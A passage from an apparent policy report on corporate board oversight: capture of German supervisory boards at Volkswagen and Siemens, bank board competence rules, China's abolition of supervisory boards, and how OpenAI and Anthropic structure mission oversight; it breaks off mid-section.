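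### Rare disasters

Wages and investment are poor measures of whether a board would catch a catastrophic risk. A company whose worker directors had prevented a disaster might have the same pay, capital and productivity as its competitors, while a company heading for disaster might outperform them until the disaster happened, because it was spending less on precautions. The small effects in the German, Finnish and French studies are therefore not evidence for or against the idea that worker directors could help to prevent a catastrophe.

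Studying disasters directly would be difficult because they are rare. Suppose 1% of companies without worker directors have a disaster each year, and worker directors cut this to 0.5%, which would be a very large benefit. A researcher who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, would need roughly this much data on each group:

7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700 company-years

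The factor of 7.85 comes from the two standards, 80% and 5%. With 100 companies in each group, the study would take 47 years. Gleason and colleagues analyzed earnings management using a total of 978 company-years, which was enough to study accounting practices because every company has accounts every year.

Near misses are more common than disasters, and a record of how often worker directors have delayed a product or forced a second safety test would be much more informative than data on wages. But board members have a duty of secrecy, so outsiders seldom learn of dangers the board caught in time. They learn far more about failures, such as the emissions fraud at Volkswagen, where workers held half the seats on the supervisory board.

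## How do supervisory boards come under the influence of those they supervise?

A supervisory board can have the votes and the information to stop something and still not want to. Overseers are captured when they come to serve the interests of the people they oversee, or of one faction. This has happened on German boards in four main ways: managers have paid worker representatives, blocs of insiders have wanted the same thing, former executives have moved up to supervise their old colleagues, and supervisors have depended on managers or on each other for their positions.

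### Volkswagen's payments to its works council leader

Klaus Volkert, a former shop-floor worker, led Volkswagen's works council from 1990 to 2005 and was one of the company's most powerful figures, according to Just Auto. He also sat on the supervisory board, which appointed the managers who bargained with him over working conditions, so they needed his goodwill.

Between 1995 and 2004, Volkswagen paid Volkert nearly €2 million in illegal bonuses. Peter Hartz, the personnel chief, admitted starting the practice. German works councillors keep their normal wages but may not earn anything extra for holding the office. Hartz bypassed the Volkswagen commission that decided councillors' pay. The company also paid for some labour leaders to take distant trips and see prostitutes, according to IndustryWeek's *Former VW Union Boss Jailed for Corruption* (2009).

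Shareholder representatives can win any ordinary vote on Volkswagen's supervisory board, but a statute specific to the company, the Volkswagen Law, requires two-thirds of the board to agree before the company builds or moves a factory. On a board of 20 that means 14 votes, so the ten shareholder members need at least four worker directors. The bonuses were meant to keep Volkert and other union representatives voting with management on strategic decisions, according to The Irish Times' *VW worker in bribery case jailed*. At roughly €200,000 a year, this was cheap for a company of Volkswagen's size, given how much influence Volkert had over the rest of the workers' side.

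The affair surfaced in June 2005. DW's *VW Verdict* reports that it began with allegations about dummy companies and bribes from suppliers, and later widened to the treatment of labour leaders. Ferdinand Piëch, chief executive until 2002 and then chair of the supervisory board, testified at Volkert's trial, DW reported. He denied knowing about the payments.

The convictions that followed established that managers paid Volkert, but not that the money changed any decision. According to openDemocracy, labour is so powerful at Volkswagen that observers speak of "co-management" rather than codetermination. Volkert might well have supported most of the managers' plans without being paid, and employees had no way of telling whether he would have.

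### How Siemens paid for a friendlier employee group

Managers at Siemens, the engineering company, tried to change who the worker directors were. In 1988, members of the union IG Metall held every worker seat on the company's supervisory board. After that year's board election, the chair of the supervisory board and several senior colleagues began planning how to weaken the union, according to findings set out by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2010). They meant to start with the works councils and change the board through them.

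In 1990, senior Siemens managers made a deal with Wilhelm Schelsky, who led a small rival employee group called the AUB. Schelsky would leave Siemens and build up the AUB with the company's money. Siemens disguised the payments as fees for consulting and training that he never provided.

| Period | How the money reached Schelsky | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 | Through a property company that did other business with Siemens | DM 8.5 million |
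| 1995–2000 | Through a leasing subsidiary | DM 17.7 million |
| 2001–2006 | From a Siemens division, on 44 invoices | €30.3 million |

At the official exchange rate, the total comes to about €43.7 million. Siemens also lent staff to the AUB's head office. Schelsky visited the personnel departments and encouraged them to pick suitable employees and tell those employees that Siemens would support their candidacy. The court found that the AUB could not have survived without Siemens's money. In return, Siemens got many workplace agreements that saved it a lot of money.

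Several people noticed that something was wrong. In 1998, the managing director of the leasing subsidiary complained that he no longer wanted to see this "filth" in his accounts, but the head of finance, who sat on the company's central management board, agreed that the payments should continue as before. In late 2005, internal auditors queried the invoices. Johannes Feldmayer, the executive who had approved them, got the auditors to drop the matter, so the audit department was not much of a check on him.

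The supervisory board chair's role is the most surprising feature of the case. One side of that board worked with managers against the other side, whereas capture usually suggests managers influencing their supervisors.

### What the courts punished

| Person | Position | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Hartz | Volkswagen personnel chief | January 2007: two years, suspended, and a €576,000 fine |
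| Klaus Volkert | Head of Volkswagen's works council | February 2008: 33 months in prison |
| Klaus-Joachim Gebauer | Volkswagen personnel manager | February 2008: one year, suspended |
| Johannes Feldmayer | Siemens management board member | November 2008: two years, suspended, and a fine |
| Wilhelm Schelsky | Head of the AUB | November 2008: four and a half years in prison |

Volkert and Gebauer lost their appeals in 2009. In 2010 the BGH upheld Schelsky's convictions for fraud and tax offences, but set aside his overall sentence and told a lower court to decide it again.

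The judges held that secretly financing candidates for a works council is a crime, but they dropped the charge of helping Feldmayer to commit a breach of trust. The law on breach of trust protects a company's assets, while the election rule protects employees' free choice, so breaking the election rule does not in itself count as a breach of trust. This distinction matters for anyone who relies on criminal law to keep supervisors independent, because the election offence carries a maximum of one year in prison, against five for breach of trust.

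German law is therefore harsher on capture that wastes a company's money, as at Volkswagen, than on capture that makes it money. The second kind is the greater danger for mission oversight, which is meant to address companies that profit by putting others at risk. The BGH did insist, however, that managers may not use profit to excuse breaking the law. It is impossible to know whether the sentences deterred anyone, because successful bribes stay secret.

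### Jobs and growth on Volkswagen's board

In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had been cheating on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected when a car was being tested and cut its nitrogen oxide emissions, which could reach 40 times the legal limit on the road. The company had installed the software in at least 11 million vehicles since 2007.

Volkswagen had strong owners. Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015) argue in *The Bug at Volkswagen* that the problem was what the strong parties on its board had in common. Their summary, also titled *The Bug at Volkswagen* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), sets out who held what.

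| Bloc | Shareholder votes | Board seats | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche and Piëch families | 50.7% | 5 | Under Piëch, building the world's biggest carmaker |
| State of Lower Saxony | 20% | 2 | Employment, which wins elections |
| Employees and unions | None | 10 | Employment |

These blocs held 17 of the 20 seats, and all of them wanted Volkswagen to grow. Outside investors who cared mainly about returns had little influence.

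The families could also pursue size without bearing much of the cost. They held their shares through a company, Porsche Automobil Holding, which owned 31.5% of Volkswagen's equity. The families owned only the half of the holding company's shares that carried votes, so their economic stake in Volkswagen was about 16%. If an acquisition destroyed €1 billion of value, they would lose roughly €160 million.

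Events in the spring of 2015 showed how the alliance worked. Piëch tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The premier of Lower Saxony, the head of the works council and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche all backed Winterkorn, and Piëch had to resign. The board could evidently defy a very powerful chair, but it did so to protect the chief executive, a few months before the fraud came out.

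Elson and colleagues think that compliance depends on some distrust between board and management, and between management and labour. They argue that nobody at Volkswagen had much reason for distrust, since all the blocs gained from the sales while the cheating stayed hidden. All of them lost heavily once it was exposed.

### Other carmakers cheated too

The argument explains why the board might not have looked hard, but it doesn't show that looking hard would have uncovered the software. Even a diligent board could have missed the cheating if engineers hid it well. The courts are still deciding who was responsible. A fifth criminal trial over the affair, with six defendants, opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026).

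Emissions cases have also involved companies that had neither employees on the parent board nor a state government among their controlling owners. FCA US, the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to mislead regulators and customers about more than 100,000 diesel vehicles. Cummins, an American engine maker, agreed in December 2023 to pay a $1.675 billion penalty, without admitting wrongdoing, over claims that it had fitted defeat devices to pickup truck engines.

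So this kind of fraud can happen without codetermination. Codetermination might still make it more likely, but there are too few carmakers to test this by comparing how often those with and without it cheated, and regulators have not investigated them all equally. Goossen and co-authors concede in Ethisphere's *Ethics, Emissions And Omissions At Volkswagen* that the board problems they see at Volkswagen are not limited to German companies.

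The most defensible part of the argument is that worker directors weakened Volkswagen's board by adding ten votes to a goal the families and the state already shared, not simply by being workers. At a company whose owners wanted to close factories, the same ten people would have been the most suspicious members of the board.

### From chief executive to chair

Heinrich von Pierer ran Siemens for more than 12 years and became chair of its supervisory board immediately afterwards, in 2005. The next year, investigators exposed a system of bribes for foreign contracts, separate from the AUB affair. Some of the payments dated from his time as chief executive, so he chaired the board that had to investigate them. NLPC's *Ex-Siemens Board Member Admits Paying Off Union Boss* (2008) notes that von Pierer and his successor as chief executive both left over the scandal. Von Pierer denied wrongdoing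 but agreed in December 2009 to pay Siemens €5 million, after the company threatened to sue him for inadequate supervision.

German chief executives used to routinely end their careers by moving to their company's supervisory board. Former chief executives know where the company's problems are likely to be, which Wirecard's supervisors did not. But former chief executives must also judge old colleagues and decisions they may have made themselves.

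*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Andres, Fernau and Theissen, 2013) examined 150 listed companies between 1998 and 2007. Where a former chief executive chaired the supervisory board, each manager earned about €125,000 to €150,000 a year more than otherwise expected. Pay was higher still when the managers had served longer alongside the former chief executive. Shareholders did not seem to object, since share prices rose slightly, if anything, when companies announced that a chief executive would become chair. Operating performance was no worse. For a management board of six, the extra pay would total less than €1 million a year, a small amount for a large company.

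That result is reassuring about profits, but a study of accounting is less so. When a company buys another for more than its net assets are worth, it records the difference as "goodwill". For example, if it pays €2 billion for a rival with net assets of €1.2 billion, it records €800 million of goodwill. If the purchase later disappoints, the company should write the goodwill down, which amounts to admitting that it overpaid. Giese and Lauer (2024), in *Former Executives as Supervisors*, collected 111 cases from 2005 to 2019 in which German executives joined their own company's supervisory board. In the five years afterwards, the probability of a write-down fell by about 11 percentage points, against a normal rate of 31%.

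The effect was stronger among companies showing signs that a write-down was due, which suggests that it didn't arise simply because the companies were doing well. Companies with former executives on their boards were also less likely to write down goodwill after large economic shocks that followed the appointments. The most likely explanation is that people dislike admitting their own mistakes. A former chief executive of an AI company might be equally slow to accept that a model released during their tenure was dangerous.

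### The two-year wait and its exception

In 2005, Germany's corporate governance code recommended that moving from the management board to chairing the supervisory board "shall not be the rule". Andres and colleagues say this had little effect. Since 2009, the law has barred members of a listed company's management board from joining its supervisory board for two years after they leave.

The one exception, which lawmakers wrote with family firms in mind, lets a former manager join the supervisory board immediately if shareholders with more than 25% of the votes propose it and the shareholders' meeting agrees. Many German companies have an owner large enough to use this exception.

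In October 2015, weeks after Volkswagen's emissions fraud became public, Hans Dieter Pötsch moved directly from finance chief to chair of the supervisory board, with the support of the Porsche and Piëch families. He had been on the management board throughout the years when the company sold the rigged cars. That does not mean he knew about the rigging, but his new position put him in charge of supervising an inquiry into colleagues he had served with.

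The evidence favours making executives wait before they join the supervisory board. Giese and Lauer found that the fall in write-downs was concentrated among executives who moved after a short gap, and among those who joined smaller boards, where one person has more influence. Companies that make people wait may be more careful in other ways, so the gap itself may explain only part of the difference. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, added pressure by announcing in December 2021 that it would stop supporting former chief executives as chairs.

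German executives mostly disliked the law because companies lose expertise during the two-year wait. That may not matter much in a steel company. At a frontier AI company, someone who had been out for two years would know little about the current models, so the same rule would sacrifice more expertise for independence.

### Nomination, pay and agenda

Supervisory board members can depend on a company even if they have never worked for it. Someone has to propose candidates before the shareholders vote, and a member who wants another term has a reason to stay agreeable to whoever does so.

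The German code sets no minimum number of independent board members (Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger, 2026, *The Governance System of Germany*). It recommends an "appropriate" number, and only among the shareholders' representatives, so it does not address whether worker directors are independent. France, the Netherlands and Denmark recommend that at least half the board be independent. In 2025, 18 of the 38 large companies that Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger examined declared that they followed the entire German code. Volkswagen reported nine departures from it, more than twice as many as any other company. Following the code is weak evidence that a board is independent, because the recommendation on independence is so easy to satisfy.

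Pay is an easier source of influence to fix. Shareholders, not managers, set German supervisors' pay, and the German corporate governance code suggests a fixed fee, which removes the direct incentive to approve whatever raises this year's profit. German unions also require their worker directors to give most of the fee to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung. This gives the directors less reason to try to keep their seats, though it gives the foundation an interest in keeping them.

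Control of the agenda is harder to see from outside. Elson and colleagues describe shareholder representatives in codetermined companies who settle much of the board's business privately with managers, partly to keep it from the worker representatives. The full board then receives its papers shortly before the meeting, or meets less often. Large boards make this easier because detailed discussion among 20 people is difficult. The practice eventually harms shareholders too, because a board their representatives have weakened to contain the worker representatives cannot supervise the managers.

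### The old network of shared directors

For much of the 20th century, German supervisors depended more on one another than on the managers of any one company. Bankers and industrialists sat on each other's boards in a network later nicknamed Deutschland AG, or Germany Inc. Hermann Josef Abs of Deutsche Bank held more than 30 board positions, according to Beyer's *The structures of the so-called "Deutschland AG"* (2013). If each board met four times a year, he would have had more than 120 meetings to attend annually.

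The number of links grows much faster than the number of seats. A person on *n* boards connects every pair of them:

links = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Someone who sits on 33 boards, as the banker Oskar Schlitter did in 1928, links 528 pairs of companies, while someone who sits on ten links 45. Capping the number of seats per person should therefore reduce these links quickly. Germany set a cap of 20 in 1931 and lowered it to ten in 1965, with up to five more seats allowed within a corporate group. The 1965 Act also banned the plainest form of mutual favour, in which managers of two companies sit on each other's supervisory boards.

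Limits on board seats had mixed results. *The Corporate Network in Germany 1896–2010* (Windolf, 2014) reports that the network's density, the share of possible links between large companies that actually existed, fell from 16.2% in 1928 to 11.1% in 1934. But the Nazis forced Jewish directors off German boards in those years, including some of the people with the most seats, so the cap does not account for the whole decline. The later limit applied to individuals, so a bank could spread its seats among its staff, and Deutsche Bank still held around 400 seats in 1989.

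The network finally broke up for financial reasons. From the mid-1990s the banks turned towards investment banking, where a seat on a client's board creates conflicts of interest, and parliament removed a tax that companies paid when they sold their shares in one another. By 2010 the network's density had fallen to 1.2%.

The network also helped banks monitor the companies they had lent to. They wanted their loans repaid, so they had good reason to watch for reckless plans, and they learned far more from a seat on the board than from published accounts. Beyer describes them as uninterested in risky strategies for raising profits. The banks were much less likely to object to conduct that hurt outsiders but kept the loans safe, such as weak competition between companies they financed.

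### Many seats, one interest

Volkswagen's supervisory board was highly varied in 2015, with members representing a founding family, a state government, a foreign investor and the workforce. This variety did little to improve oversight because the main blocs gained from the growth that the emissions fraud supported. In the case of the delayed AI model, a board of founders, investors and employees who own shares could look just as varied, yet all of them would profit from an early release.

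The payments at Volkswagen and Siemens also support this point. Managers made them because some worker representatives had different interests from management, and they wanted to win those representatives over or reduce their number. Siemens had to disguise its payments for about 16 years, at some expense and risk, because IG Metall would have fought the plan had it known.

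## What has banking learned from separating supervision from management?

The members of Wirecard's supervisory board did not know where to look for trouble, and most of Volkswagen's had little reason to look. Since the financial crisis of 2007–08, banking regulators have tried to prevent both failings by law. They prescribe who may sit on a bank's board, which committees it must have and whom those committees may question. They also check whether the board is doing its job.

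### Why banks are a useful comparison

A bank's shareholders, like those in the example of the delayed AI model, can lose only what their shares are worth, which is very little compared with the damage a bank can do. At the 29 largest German banks just before the crisis, assets averaged about 51 times shareholders' equity, according to figures in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009). At that ratio, a 2% fall in asset values wipes out that equity, and any further loss falls on lenders or taxpayers.

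Suppose a bank has €100 billion in assets and €2 billion in equity, and its managers propose a bet with an even chance of gaining €3 billion or losing €4 billion.

| Who is affected | If the bet succeeds | If it fails | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +€3 billion | −€2 billion | +€0.5 billion |
| Lenders and taxpayers | 0 | −€2 billion | −€1 billion |
| Everyone together | +€3 billion | −€4 billion | −€0.5 billion |

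A board that served only shareholders would approve a risky bet. In the 2007–2008 financial crisis, German taxpayers had to rescue four banks that the state wholly or partly owned: WestLB, IKB, Sachsen LB and BayernLB.

The risks were also hard to understand. Many banks had bought securities backed by American home loans. The journalist Wolfgang Münchau, whom Hau and Thum quote, called most supervisory board members at the troubled banks "financially illiterate". An AI company's board may similarly struggle to understand test results.

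A bank's bad decisions eventually appear as losses in its own accounts, so researchers can see which boards did badly. AI companies may be harder to judge this way, because an AI model could do great harm to strangers without its maker losing money.

### Rules for functions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024), the banking rules usually called CRD VI, distinguishes between two functions of a bank's management body but does not prescribe how many boards a bank must have. In its "management function", the body runs the business, and in its "supervisory function", it oversees the people who do. In Germany, each function has its own board. On a one-tier board, the non-executive directors supervise. Jones Day's *Governance under CRD VI* (2024) explains that the people running the bank include the chief executive and senior managers, even if they have no board seat.

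The Basel Committee, in which central banks and regulators agree global standards, took the same approach in its 2015 principles for bank governance, favouring neither a one-tier nor a two-tier board structure.

Banks are mainly responsible for checking that board members have a good reputation and enough knowledge, skills and experience. According to Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024), the earlier EU rules did not settle how or when regulators should make their own assessment, and had no framework for vetting people in other important posts, such as the head of risk. CRD VI sets out common rules for both groups. PwC Legal reports that in February 2026 two EU authorities began consulting on the details, including the questionnaires and CVs that banks must send to regulators.

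The European Banking Authority, which writes guidelines for banks and regulators, has proposed in a draft for consultation that every board member and senior manager have a written statement of their role and duties (EBA, 2025). After a failure, these statements would make it harder for anyone to say that the problem was somebody else's job.

### How a warning reaches a bank's supervisors

Suppose the head of risk at a large German bank believes that a popular new loan will lose far more in a recession than the sales staff expect. The chief executive disagrees and wants to go ahead. The bank rules then work roughly as follows:

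1. The head of risk can take the warning directly to the supervisory board. The EBA's draft guidelines call for this access whenever it is needed, according to PwC's *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU*.
2. The board's risk committee, which may not include any executives, considers the warning. Under section 25d of the German Banking Act, its chair can question the heads of risk control and internal audit directly, although the managers must be told.
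3. The committee can ask outside experts for advice. It can also decide what information about risk it wants to receive and how often.
4. The managers cannot remove the head of risk without the supervisory board's prior approval. The Basel principles add that a bank should announce such a removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator.

Supervisory boards at German banks had the right to direct questioning years before the Wirecard reform gave a similar right to other listed companies. The protection of the head of risk against dismissal goes further than that reform. It would not stop managers from cutting the risk team's budget or leaving its head out of meetings, so the supervisory board would need to watch for those too.

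None of this helps much if the supervisors don't understand the warning.

### Who supervised Germany's largest banks

Hau and Thum looked up the careers of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks at the start of 2008. They gave each member one point for each of 14 qualifications the member had: three in education (such as a degree in economics), six in finance experience, and five in management experience. Thirteen of the banks were state-owned. The table compares the members who represented the owners.

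| | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever worked in a bank | 36.7% | 14.2% |
| Had worked in trading or investment | 36.7% | 10.1% |
| Had experience of US financial markets | 20.9% | 2.6% |
| Were politicians or senior officials | 5.8% | 48.1% |
| Average finance score, out of six | 1.51 | 0.39 |

All of these banks had separate supervisors, so separation alone clearly did not guarantee that the supervisors understood banking.

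The study cannot show whether worker directors knew more or less than the owners' representatives. Public information about their careers was often missing, and the data record bank work experience for only 3.6% of worker directors at state-owned banks. That figure is almost certainly too low, since many of them were presumably employees of the bank they supervised.

Hau and Thum then added up the losses that 25 of the banks reported between January 2007 and September 2008. The private banks lost an average of 0.43% of their assets and the state-owned banks 1.70%. Much of the gap comes from IKB, which lost about 10% of its assets. IKB was formally a private bank, but Hau and Thum counted it as state-owned because its largest shareholder was KfW, the state development bank. Without IKB, the state-owned average falls to about 0.93%, still more than twice the private average.

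To see whether supervisors' knowledge was related to losses, they estimated this equation:

log(losses ÷ total assets) = *a* + *b* × finance competence

"Finance competence" is a logarithmic version of the board's average finance score, and *b* is estimated at −1.083. A board one standard deviation (0.428) above another therefore had losses about 37% lower relative to assets. Hau and Thum give 46%, treating the difference in logarithms as a percentage.

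Education and management experience showed no clear relationship with losses. The sample is too small to prove that they don't matter, but an AI company should not assume that distinguished executives and professors can judge a safety test.

### What the correlation can support

Finance experience explained only about 15% of the variation in banks' loss rates. It was the only one of the three kinds of competence with a statistically clear effect, and testing several measures makes it more likely that one will look important by chance.

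Causation could also run the other way, since a reckless chief executive might arrange for supervisors who ask few questions. Hau and Thum tried to rule this out by using only the differences in supervisors' competence that could be predicted from state ownership and the share of political appointees, neither of which a chief executive controls. The results were similar.

This method works only if state ownership affected losses solely through the board's competence, which is doubtful. State-owned banks also earned about €40,000 in operating profit per employee a year, compared with €200,000 at private banks, although profits varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Hau and Thum suggest that low profits may have tempted managers into risky investments. They think weak supervision also helps to explain the low profits, but some of these banks may have lacked a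 good business.

Low executive pay, which could have kept state-owned banks from attracting good managers, looks like a weak alternative to supervision as an explanation for their losses. These banks paid their executives only about 9.5% less than private banks of similar size, and across the sample higher pay went with larger losses.

Competent supervisors could have reduced losses by questioning risky investments or by choosing better managers. Hau and Thum think the second is closer to how supervisory boards usually behave. At an AI company, expertise would then matter most when the board was choosing a chief executive, well before anyone proposed a dangerous release.

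### Expert boards can still take too much risk

Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, review later research from many countries. Most of the studies link competent boards to better results, but the details vary. In a study of 479 American banks, financial experience gained inside the bank was associated with less need for a government bailout, while outside experience had no clear effect. This is a problem for anyone who wants supervisors to be both expert and independent.

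*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. This suggests that the directors understood the risks and accepted them because taking them was good for shareholders, as in the example of the bet. Expertise helps a board understand what it is approving without making it care about outsiders.

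A strong risk department may be a better safeguard than a second board. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) examined 72 American bank groups and found that those whose risk managers had more authority and independence before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. This too is a correlation, since careful banks may choose to have strong risk managers. But American banks have one-tier boards, so a second board cannot explain the difference.

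### Fifteen years of compulsory expertise

Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board "as a whole" to have the knowledge, skills and experience to do its job. BaFin, the German financial regulator, can check whether members are qualified.

Hau and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with the 17 remaining banks from the original group. The scores had risen only slightly. State-owned banks still lagged well behind, and the banks whose boards had known most about finance in 2008 were generally still ahead. BaFin had rejected very few candidates since 2010.

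A low number of rejections doesn't prove that vetting is weak, because banks may stop nominating people they expect the regulator to refuse. But if that had happened on a large scale, the scores should have risen more. Hau and colleagues blame the legal standard, which they consider too vague for BaFin to turn down a poorly qualified candidate.

A board's average score may miss some of the improvement in its expertise. If a board of 20 replaces a member who has no financial experience with a specialist who scores six out of six, its average rises by only 0.3 points, but it now has someone who can explain a complicated security to the other members. The legal standard allows for this because it applies to the board as a whole, though one specialist is enough only if the other members listen.

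Swiss law bars a bank's directors from also managing it, and the regulator, FINMA, vets them, but Credit Suisse still needed rescuing in March 2023. According to the journalist Dirk Schütz, whom Hau and colleagues quote, its board at one stage included the head of a drug company, as vice chair, and a specialist in self-driving cars. Schütz writes that FINMA "nodded off" all the appointments.

### Italy's experiment with two boards

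Italian law has let companies choose a two-tier board since 2004. Several banks adopted one around 2007, mostly as part of mergers. When Banca Intesa and Sanpaolo IMI merged in 2007 to form Intesa Sanpaolo, a leader from one bank chaired the supervisory board and a leader from the other chaired the management board. UBI Banca, also formed by a merger that year, had two boards as well.

Nearly all of these banks later returned to a single board. Mediobanca, an investment bank, gave up its second board after little more than a year. Intesa's shareholders voted for the change in February 2016, and UBI followed in 2019.

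Intesa presented its move to a single board as a simplification that would also make its structure more familiar to international investors. Its supervisory board had both overseen the managers and approved the bank's strategic guidelines, so its work overlapped with the management board's. The new board had up to 19 members, five of whom formed a committee to monitor management. The bank therefore kept a distinct group of supervisors, but they now sat on the same board as the other directors.

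The fact that Italian banks dropped their second boards is weak evidence that two boards supervise badly. Intesa came through the financial crisis without a state rescue while it had two boards. A second board also provides senior posts for the leaders of two merging banks, so it becomes less useful when those leaders retire. The Italian experience does suggest that banks will not keep a second board for long if it is optional and repeats work done elsewhere. An AI company that adopted one voluntarily could drop it just as easily, perhaps when it became inconvenient.

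### Why Chinese banks abolished their supervisory boards

China's largest banks had supervisory boards until 2025 because the law required them. These boards were much weaker than German ones. They could not appoint or dismiss the separate board of directors, and Mayer Brown's *A New Chapter* (2024) describes supervisors at Chinese companies as inactive in practice.

Jiang and He explain in *Audit committee systems* that the 2023 revision of China's company law let an audit committee of the board of directors take over the supervisors' work. But the securities regulator soon told listed companies to abolish their supervisory boards before 2026, according to the financial news service 智通財經 (2025), and in December 2025 alone more than ten banks announced that they were doing so.

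The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) had moved earlier to dissolve its board of supervisors. Its *Notice of Annual General Meeting for the Year 2024* (2025) asked shareholders to approve the change in June 2025, citing the new law, regulators' requirements and the bank's own governance practices. The banking regulator had approved it by late September, according to FilingReader's *ICBC revamps governance, dissolves board of supervisors* (2025). Bank of China made the same change that month, according to FilingReader's *Bank of China amends articles, dissolves board of supervisors* (2025).

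These reasons concern compliance and are not evidence that an audit committee supervises better. Industry insiders in GMT8 Press' *Bank cancels supervisory board, governance reform faces new challenges* (2025) expected lower costs and greater efficiency, but thought banks still had to ensure the new supervisors were independent and expert enough.

Lü Chenglong, a legal scholar at Shenzhen University, raises a more basic problem in *正视难题* (roughly "Facing the difficulties", 2026). Audit committee members are also directors, so they have to supervise a board they sit on. Lü thinks lawmakers caused much of the trouble by giving the committees all the supervisory boards' powers, including tasks the old boards had been unable to do well. He would turn the committees into smaller-scale expert bodies that mainly check whether the company follows the law and its own rules.

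The failure of Baoshang Bank shows how little the old system could do against a determined owner. The billionaire Xiao Jianhua's holding company illegally controlled the bank, even though the law required Baoshang to have a supervisory board. Ling (2020), in *Corporate Governance Is No Substitute for Effective Supervision Over Banks*, argues that weak outside oversight was an important cause of such problems, and that regulators have to stop ill-intentioned shareholders from taking control of banks.

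China's reversal is evidence against supervisory boards that cannot choose or remove the people they supervise. It has less bearing on German boards, which can do both. An AI company that set up a supervisory board of respected outsiders with no power over appointments would be closer to the Chinese model than the German one.

### Boards that do not ask

Even boards with real powers and qualified members may not use those powers. The European Central Bank (ECB), which has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, has repeatedly found that bank boards do not challenge managers enough, meaning that they do not test proposals seriously, with some chance of changing them. In its priorities for 2024 to 2026, the ECB told banks to correct weaknesses in how their boards worked, who sat on them and how well they oversaw managers.

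The banks the ECB supervises include some with one board and some with two, so a second board does not seem to ensure that directors speak up. It is harder to tell whether it helps a little, because an outside supervisor can see that nobody asked a question but not always whether the directors were timid, satisfied or badly informed.

In July 2024 the ECB published a draft guide on governance and risk culture. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, notes that the EBA's proposed governance guidelines largely match what the ECB expects. The ECB has also changed how it follows up on the problems it finds. Its *Streamlining supervision* (2025) describes responses that depend on how serious the risk is.

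### What an outside regulator adds

Regulators read a board's minutes and the papers its directors received, so they do not have to rely on what its chair tells them. If three years of minutes contain no difficult question about the bank's riskiest business, regulators can ask why. They can also compare boards across banks, which no director can easily do.

German law lets the financial regulator, BaFin, do more than read minutes. BaFin can send representatives to a bank's supervisory board meetings, where they may speak. BaFin can also require the board to meet, put items on the agenda, and demand the removal of an unfit board member. Worker directors are an exception, because only the codetermination laws govern their removal.

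At Wirecard, a regulator with such powers could have backed Tina Kleingarn when she asked for more information about the loan guarantees. But directors who know that a regulator will read the minutes may have their real discussion before the meeting and then ask prepared questions for show. Managers may also write board papers with the regulator in mind.

Compulsory expertise has the clearest logic of the tools regulators have, but its record is disappointing in Germany, where the regulator rarely enforced it. The evidence for protecting risk managers is somewhat better. The benefit of having a regulator watch the board is hard to measure, because regulators watch every large bank and rarely publish the mistakes they prevent.

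Banks can also influence their regulators. Hau and Thum think bank lobbying helped make supervision lenient before the crisis, and they recommend better boards partly because regulators cannot always be trusted to be strict. EU law now makes regulators' staff wait before taking a job at a bank they supervised, much as German executives must wait before joining their own company's supervisory board. In April 2026 the EBA issued guidelines on regulators' independence, which include internal channels for reporting breaches of conflict-of-interest rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA Final Report on guidelines on supervisory independence of competent authorities* (2026).

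An AI company could adopt many of the bank rules on its own. It could set up a risk committee without executives and require some of its members to understand AI. It could also invite an outside body to read the minutes and attend board meetings. But the company could withdraw that invitation after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

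## How do frontier AI companies separate management from mission oversight now?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set up a mission guardian, a separate body with power over the company's directors, although no law required it. Each company has a single American board that includes executives, not a two-tier board, and the guardian chooses some or all of the directors. Meta and Google have no mission guardian.

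### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was a non-profit whose directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

Investors, led by Microsoft, had put billions of dollars into the subsidiary but had no vote on the dismissal. Microsoft instead put pressure on the board by offering jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026), and signed an open letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. If the staff had left, the non-profit would have kept control of the computers and code but lost almost everyone who knew how to use them. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of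 the directors who had voted him out left the board.

Accounts of the directors' motives differ. Fortune mentions reports that safety concerns played a part, while an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust. If the review is right, nobody was trying to stop a dangerous model, and the episode only partly tested mission oversight. It showed that a guardian's legal power could hold against staff and investors for four days. The directors explained very little in public, which gave the staff little reason to support them. A board that could point to an alarming test result might do better.

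### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public benefit. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation. Under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors, a power far beyond the appointment rights German law would allow.

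The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which under the memorandum can demand changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore give managers instructions, which a German supervisory board cannot do.

Stokel-Walker's description suggests that an ordinary release goes roughly like this:

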